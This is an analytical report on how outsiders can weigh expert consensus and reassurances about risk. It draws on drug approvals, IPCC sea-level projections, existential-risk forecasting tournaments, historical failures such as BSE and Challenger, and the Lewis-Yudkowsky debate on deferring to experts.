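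A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. It counts every new entry in the warnings section of a label as a safety action, which Downing's study did not, so the record for accelerated approval appears much worse. By this count, 36 of the drugs (69 per cent) later had some safety action. Only six received a new boxed warning, and two were withdrawn for safety reasons.

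None of these studies can provide a likelihood ratio, because they leave out the drugs that regulators rejected. Suppose one in ten of the drugs that companies submitted was too dangerous to sell. Approval would then have cut the risk from 10 to 1.4 per cent, which implies a ratio of about 8. If only one in 50 was too dangerous, the same 1.4 per cent would imply a ratio of about 1.5. A patient can learn from the withdrawal rate how often approved drugs have failed, but not how much the FDA's review reduced the risk.

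### Sea level and the least dramatic answer

Unlike drug regulators, who give a yes-or-no answer, climate scientists publish numbers, so researchers can check whether they tend to err in one direction. The best-known projections come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are written by scientists and approved by governments. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that these reports tend to understate future climate change.

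Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one because they value restraint, scepticism and moderation. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists may also hold back because they fear being called alarmist.

The main example is sea level, which the IPCC projected in 2001 would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster in summer than the models had predicted. The IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

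Some errors went the other way. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, overpredicted both warming and sea-level rise. Temperatures were broadly in line with the projections in its next three reports. Brysse and colleagues also relied on comparisons that other researchers had already made, rather than on a representative sample of projections. Several of those comparisons used much the same data, so two findings that the sea rose faster than the IPCC expected are mostly measurements of the same rise.

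The IPCC's projections were more accurate in a longer comparison. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared its 1996 report with three decades of satellite measurements (Tulane University, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*). The report had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 centimetre, so the projection was accurate partly because the errors offset each other.

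The error about ice may have come from ignorance rather than a dislike of drama. In the 1990s scientists knew little about how warm seawater could destabilise the Antarctic ice sheet from below. A panel that leaves out a process because it cannot calculate the effect is in practice assuming the effect is zero, however bold its members are. NASA's early risk estimates were too low for a similar reason. If restraint had been the main cause, the IPCC should also have underestimated the other contributions to sea level. One report is not enough to settle the matter, but it favours ignorance over restraint as the explanation.

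Regional projections do not consistently err in one direction either. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, found that the observed change was within the 90 per cent confidence interval across 96 per cent of the ocean area studied. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others, and tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, such as melted ice.

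The evidence that consensus estimates lean cautious is stronger for worst-case projections. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018) finds that individual studies generally give higher upper estimates for this century than the IPCC does. This may be because groups seeking consensus settle on cautious figures. It may also be because the studies define "upper" differently, for instance as a level with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded instead of 17 per cent. Nobody can yet check which estimates are better. Upper estimates since 2013 range from 0.5 to 2.5 metres, a far wider range than in 2007, so specialists now agree less about the worst case.

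If Brysse and colleagues are right, an outsider should give more weight to alarming conclusions than to reassuring ones. Suppose a panel that is cautious about raising alarm calls 98 per cent of small risks small, but also calls half of large risks small. The panel is then only about twice as likely to call a risk small if it really is small than if it is large. It is 25 times as likely to call a risk large if it really is large. Critics who accuse climate scientists of alarmism assume the opposite bias, but the record since the 1990s gives them little support.

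### Forecasts of catastrophe

Nobody can compile a record of human extinctions, so the Forecasting Research Institute instead tried to find out whether people who forecast ordinary events well also agree about catastrophes. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, 169 people answered questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Some were experts on those threats, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

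The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert at 6 per cent. Few people changed their minds during months of discussion, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. But that skill shows how well they understood the other participants, who could all have been wrong.

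By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue.

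The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. Taking the median could not remove the errors that most participants shared.

Underestimating progress in AI was one such error. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

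| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly AI was improving, and someone who misjudged that would probably get all of them wrong. The combined ratio should therefore be much lower, perhaps not far above what each question gives alone, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

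The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. The two groups tied overall, but they were not equally accurate on every subject.

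The correlations between participants' accuracy scores and their estimates of the long-term risks of catastrophe were all close to zero. An outsider therefore cannot use these scores to decide whether to believe the superforecasters' lower estimates or the experts' higher ones.

The test was too weak to show that skill is irrelevant to judging catastrophes. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or trends that hardly changed, so they did little to separate good forecasters from bad. The world's survival for three years also provides almost no evidence about which estimate is better. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, it favours the 1 per cent estimate over the 6 per cent one by a likelihood ratio of about 1.002.

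*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress. One of the tests was MATH, so his result partly overlaps with the earlier evidence. The review recommends scoring forecasters on questions that will be settled within six to 24 months, but treats extending such scores to the distant future as an open problem.

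The next large set of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. Some are about smaller disasters, which happen often enough to check the forecasts, and the results might show who understands the larger ones. But both groups made nearly the same forecast for epidemics, about two international emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so the outcome will not show which group to believe about a pandemic that could end humanity.

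## What separates the cases that were right from those that were wrong

Records such as the FDA's drug approvals show how often one kind of reassurance fails, but an outsider usually has to judge a single reassurance. She can start by asking how the people behind it came to agree. The table gives answers to six such questions for the main cases. They describe the situation while decision-makers were relying on the reassurance, except for MMR, where they describe 2019, after the large studies.

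| Case and result | Had anyone looked where harm would show? | Had enough time passed? | Was the evidence independent? | Who would pay for admitting the risk? | Did anyone answer the objections? | Did doubts reach decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis: wrong | No, the Fed's model left out bank failures | No, house prices had yet to fall nationwide | No, the IMF relied on the Fed | IMF staff, in their careers | Rarely | Some did, with little effect |
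| Opioids: wrong | No, hospital stays were short | No, nobody followed patients up | No, hundreds of papers cited one letter | Drug companies and experts they paid | No, "pseudoaddiction" explained the signs away | Few did |
| BSE: wrong | No, the evidence was about scrapie | No, the disease took years to appear | No, committees shared one comparison | Farmers and their ministry | No, even after the cat | Yes, but later statements dropped the warning |
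| Challenger: wrong | Yes, and O-rings had burned | No, 24 flights were too few | No, each launch became a precedent | NASA and Thiokol | No, managers overruled them | Not those of Thiokol's engineers |
| Covid-19 planning: wrong | No, the exercise stopped at 50 cases | No, there had been only two outbreaks | No, four governments used one assessment | Nobody obvious | Rarely | Mostly not |
| MMR: right | Yes, in national registers | Yes | Yes | Health officials | Yes, with new studies | Yes |
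| Recombinant DNA: right | Yes, in mice | Mostly | Partly | The biologists | Mostly, by experiment | Yes, the experts raised them |
| Colliders: right so far | Yes, in dense stars | Yes, over a billion years | Partly | The physicists | Mostly | Partly, as the wording grew more confident |

### Which questions separate the cases

In all three cases where the reassurance has held up, any harm had had time to appear, and someone had looked where it would have been visible. In four of the five failures, neither was true. The exception is Challenger, where the damage was visible for years but managers misread it as evidence of a safety margin.

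A "no" to either of these questions limits what the other answers can add. If a hazard would leave the same records whether it was deadly or harmless, having more committees read them hardly helps. Five honest, independent committees, each with evidence that favours safety by a ratio of 1.05, have a combined ratio of only 1.28, while three independent studies with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64.

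Knowing who had something to lose is much less helpful for telling the right cases from the wrong ones. Somebody had money, a career or a reputation at stake in seven of the eight cases, including all three where the reassurance was correct. Such a stake is a reason to check the answers to the other questions more carefully.

An outsider who doesn't understand the science can often still tell whether someone has answered an objection, because a real answer addresses the specific way the critic thinks harm could happen. When critics feared that bacteria might carry a tumour virus into animals, biologists tested this by feeding such bacteria to mice. When Richard Lacey warned about BSE, a committee of MPs suggested that he had lost touch with the real world, which did not address whether beef was safe.

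Perfect agreement in a large group can be suspicious. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people is independently 95 per cent likely to hold a view, all 100 will hold it only about 0.6 per cent of the time, although at least 90 almost always will. If a hundred experts report no dissent, the evidence is overwhelming, they have influenced one another, or somebody has left the dissent out. Agreement in a group of four is not suspicious, because all four would hold the view 81 per cent of the time.

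### Where the pattern breaks

The biologists who called recombinant DNA safe were right, even though they wanted to do the experiments. The Southwood Working Party wrongly called the risk from BSE remote, with nothing obvious to gain from saying so. Miller uses the term *epistemic misfortune* for cases like this, in which something systematically misleads people who seem justified in their view.

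Having no stake in the answer removes one reason to give false reassurance, but it does not provide evidence. Suppose a disinterested panel cannot test for a danger, and calls the risk small 95 per cent of the time when it is small and 80 per cent of the time when it is large. The panel is then about 1.2 times as likely to call a small risk small as to call a large risk small. Suppose some scientists with a stake in the answer also call 95 per cent of small risks small, but have a test that detects 90 per cent of large ones. If they hide half of their bad results, they will call 55 per cent of large risks small, and the ratio is 1.7. If outsiders can check the work, so that the scientists can hide only one bad result in ten, the ratio rises to 5.

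The kind of knowledge experts have also matters. Rae and Alexander distinguish three advantages experts may have over other people: private information, an understanding of causes, and general forecasting skill. All three are weakest where there is little past data and nobody understands the causes well. Southwood's group was in that position in 1989. Physicists had no record of collider disasters either, but they could calculate what a black hole would do to a white dwarf and check whether old white dwarfs still existed.

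MMR, judged on what was known in 1998, is also an exception to the pattern. The direct evidence was weak and several of the answers would have been "no", yet the officials were right. A poorly supported reassurance will often be true if the danger was improbable to begin with. Before Columbia's last launch, asking whether engineers' doubts had reached managers would have revealed little, because engineers do not seem to have been worried about the foam until it hit the wing on that flight.

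### Which cases met Miller's conditions

Miller's first condition for a knowledge-based consensus is that members share standards and mean the same things by their terms. The MMR researchers, the biologists and the collider physicists largely met it. So did the economists at the Fed and the IMF, but their shared methods left the same gaps in their work. Opioid researchers did not, since they counted different things as addiction. NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the same risk that differed by up to a factor of a thousand. In Britain, "beef is safe" meant one thing to officials and another to much of the public. The pandemic planners met the condition only partly, because their figures for influenza and for a new coronavirus rested on different assumptions.

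None of the five failures met the condition that varied lines of evidence agree. The MMR case clearly did. The recombinant DNA case met it for the laboratory bacteria, but less well for the most dangerous experiments. The collider physicists had several arguments, but these relied on much of the same theory.

Social diversity was greatest for MMR, with studies from several countries and funders. The biologists' consensus became more diverse once residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had examined the question and agreed. The physicists' consensus was hardly diverse, since half of their profession used the laboratory whose safety they were judging. Southwood's group was more diverse than the ministry it advised, but it depended on that ministry's vets. In the other four failures, the people who agreed had similar training, the same employer or the same sources of money.

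The colliders have been safe even though the consensus about them does not meet these conditions. This is consistent with Miller's account, because a consensus that fails the conditions may still be correct, and its members may have excellent reasons for their view. But an outsider then has to rely on those reasons, such as the published calculations about white dwarfs, because the agreement adds no evidence beyond them.

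### Why eight cases cannot prove a checklist

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. It is easy to call 24 flights "too few" after the 25th has failed, or to call an objection serious after it has proved correct. Someone who filled in the table before the outcomes were known might have written that two centuries of experience with scrapie were long enough, and that the comparison with BSE was sound.

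With only eight cases, a worthless question can also look useful by chance. If someone answered each of 40 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for every case, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one question would separate the five failures from the three successes perfectly, in one direction or the other. The six questions have better support than coin tosses because there are reasons to expect them to matter, but the table does not prove that they do.

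A proper test would need many ordinary disputes as well as famous ones. A reader's comment on the blog post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* proposes collecting past controversies, coding each for features like these, recording who was right, and checking which rules of thumb the data support. The people coding the features should not know the outcomes. Miller leaves the question of how common knowledge-based consensus is in science to future research.

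### From a likelihood ratio to a remaining risk

If one in ten hazards of some kind is large, the odds that any one of them is small are 9 to 1. A consensus with a ratio of 1.03, like that of economists' growth forecasts from April of the year before, raises the odds to 9.27 to 1, which still leaves a 9.7 per cent chance that the hazard is large. A ratio of 4, roughly that of the forecasts from October of the year itself, raises the odds to 36 to 1 and lowers that chance to 2.7 per cent. A ratio of 20, which might come from several good studies with different weaknesses, raises the odds to 180 to 1 and lowers the chance to 0.6 per cent.

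Suppose also that a large risk would lead to a disaster costing £5 billion, and that a precaution would halve the damage.

| Likelihood ratio of the consensus | Remaining risk | Average saving from the precaution | Worth £10 million? | Worth £50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 9.7% | £243 million | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2.7% | £68 million | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 0.6% | £14 million | Yes | No |

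Even in the last row, where the experts who call the risk small are more than 99 per cent likely to be right, a decision-maker should spend the £10 million. The ratio for the consensus would have to be about 28 before she could sensibly save the money. She can therefore believe the experts and still take the precaution. The IMF overlooked this before 2008, and so did the British government over BSE.

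The same arithmetic can justify doing nothing. If only one hazard in 1,000 were large, a consensus with a ratio of 20 would leave a risk of about 1 in 20,000. The precaution would then save £125,000 on average, far less than it costs. Without a base rate, someone could argue for almost any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster.

Precautions can also do harm. The 1976 swine flu vaccine paralysed some of the people who received it, and some patients suffered badly when doctors stopped their opioids abruptly. These harms belong in the calculation along with the financial cost.

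Precautions are most attractive when they take little time or money, are easy to reverse and are likely to produce information. Waiting until the afternoon, as Thiokol suggested, would have delayed NASA's launch by a few hours. The moratorium on recombinant DNA delayed some research, but it gave biologists time to plan safeguards and tests. Inspecting slaughterhouses in 1990 would have shown ministers whether the rules meant to keep beef safe were working.

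### Should an outsider defer to the experts?

Outsiders who work through these questions are judging people who know far more than they do. In 2017, two writers published opposite views on how often outsiders should trust themselves to do that.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who was then studying biological risks, defended what he calls *epistemic modesty*. He imagines two equally able people looking at the same tree. One is 80 per cent sure of some claim about it and the other is 40 per cent sure. An observer with no reason to trust one more than the other would settle on 60 per cent, and Lewis thinks the two people should too. Averaging also reduces error. If people guess independently and have no shared bias, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the typical error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth.

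Lewis thinks an outsider should give her own opinion almost no weight beside the experts' opinions, because experts are usually better judges. He compares her to someone who owns a sundial but has access to an atomic clock. He thinks she should believe the relevant experts if they agree, and should not be confident of any answer if they are divided.

When people distrust experts because of some bias, he asks how they themselves are any better, which is a good reply. Political ideology may distort economics, for instance, but it distorts amateur economics too. Even a drug company that only wants favourable evidence will find it easier to get if the drug works. This is true of a proper trial, but not of weak evidence such as the 1980 letter about addiction.

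In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that how much to trust an institution should depend on its incentives. He would not try to outguess the price of a heavily traded share, because thousands of skilled people are looking for mistakes in it, and anyone who finds one can make money by trading, which also corrects the price. But only the Bank of Japan could correct Japan's monetary policy. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who saw a mistake could neither fix it nor profit from it. Yudkowsky therefore thought the bank's confidence was little evidence of whether it was competent.

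The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts much of this. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that going against an institution can make sense when bad incentives stop it from adopting sensible policies, even if many of its own experts know better. The IMF before 2008 partly fits that description, since many of its staff doubted what it published.

But bad incentives show only that an institution could be wrong, and almost every institution has some. Yudkowsky himself warns against lazy cynicism in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*. His example is American babies who died because hospitals were not using a better intravenous food. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch it from another state, so a cynic would be wrong to say that parents did not really care. Someone who finds corruption wherever she looks learns nothing from finding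 it, because she would have found it whether or not it was there.

His main example is also weaker than he thought. He wrote that Japan's output had been falling until the bank began to create much more money in 2013, and that it then grew by 2.3 per cent. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that, apart from the global recession, output had not been falling before 2013, and that there was no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also mostly stayed below the bank's 2 per cent target until 2022. Barnett does not conclude that creating more money was a mistake, but the episode does not show that an outsider knew better.

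### Choosing between experts

Yudkowsky's best reply to Lewis is that an outsider seldom has to outthink a whole profession. On Japan, he sided with economists who already disagreed with the bank. He compares choosing between experts to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. He thinks a person can often pick a side in a dispute between experts, but can expect to improve on a field's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work.

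Several of this report's cases support him. For example, an outsider who couldn't design a booster rocket could still have found reason to prefer the engineers' estimate of the Shuttle's risk to the managers' by comparing both with the record of earlier rockets.

Lewis replies that picking the right expert is a skill, and that few people have shown they have it. He accepts that some professions go badly wrong, but doubts that outsiders can reliably tell which. In his experience, even people known for backing successful dissenters are right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time.

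To his credit, Yudkowsky openly reports some of his own failures. He endorsed a writer's theory of obesity and later counted that as a bad mistake. He also bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted, after experiments had ruled out 90 per cent of the range where it might be. If the particle was equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the bet made sense only for someone who would have given the physicists less than about a 91 per cent chance of being right before those experiments. They found the particle in the remaining tenth. One lost bet is weak evidence about anybody's judgement, but Yudkowsky took it as a reason to trust physicists more.

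Deferring to experts is also difficult because an outsider first has to decide who the experts are. Lewis mentions astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it required, but knew much less about whether anyone could build an engine to provide it. British ministers had a similar problem with BSE, because specialists in animal disease could not tell them what was happening in slaughterhouses.

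The choice of comparison group can also determine the answer. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* points out that climate scientists look very reliable if classed as mainstream scientists, and much less reliable if classed as people who predict doom. Neither label reflects the evidence for global warming. To choose sensibly between them, an outsider has to look at that evidence, which strict deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

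Lewis also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a rule as strict as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. He makes an exception for the rule itself, and concedes that the exception is inelegant.

He has a better answer to the complaint that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. He suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also accounts for what others think. A researcher can then pursue an idea that she thinks is probably wrong. People should usually share the first estimate, because it gives others new information to combine. If the judges in an information cascade had announced their private evidence instead of their verdicts, the later judges could have learned from all of it.

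### The record of dissenters

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, is the standard example of someone who confidently predicted disaster and was wrong. In an article that grew into his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve between 1970 and 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*. Famines in those years killed millions, not hundreds of millions. Large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the world's population was more than twice as large, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). Both articles are hostile to Ehrlich, and most of the deaths in the 1960s came from a single famine in China, but his forecast was far too high by any count.

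According to Population Connection, a group sympathetic to his cause, he argued that he could not have foreseen the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops that raised harvests in Asia. This is only partly convincing, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when the book came out. He also said he had issued the warning to prevent the disaster. A successful warning can look like a false alarm, but slower population growth could not have saved hundreds of millions of people within so few years.

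The alarm also had harmful effects. Dorling writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some parts of the world. Being wrong did little to reduce his audience. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* reports that the book sold 3 million copies and that he was still appearing on television as an expert in 2023.

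Ehrlich is an imperfect example of a dissenter, because many politicians and officials of the 1960s shared his fear of famine. Among other dissenters, Rajan was largely right about the financial system, Boisjoly was right about the O-rings, Lacey was half right about BSE, and Wakefield was wrong about MMR. These are the dissenters people remember, so their records cannot show how often dissenters in general are right.

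A dissenter who is probably wrong can still change what a decision-maker should do. The consensus with a ratio of 20 left a risk of 0.6 per cent. Suppose a critic with separate evidence disagrees, and that such critics speak up four times as often when a risk is large as when it is small. The risk rises to 2.2 per cent, which makes the £50 million precaution worth buying even though the experts are still almost 98 per cent likely to be right. A critic who predicts disaster whatever the evidence is equally likely to object whether the risk is large or small, so the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 0.6 per cent.
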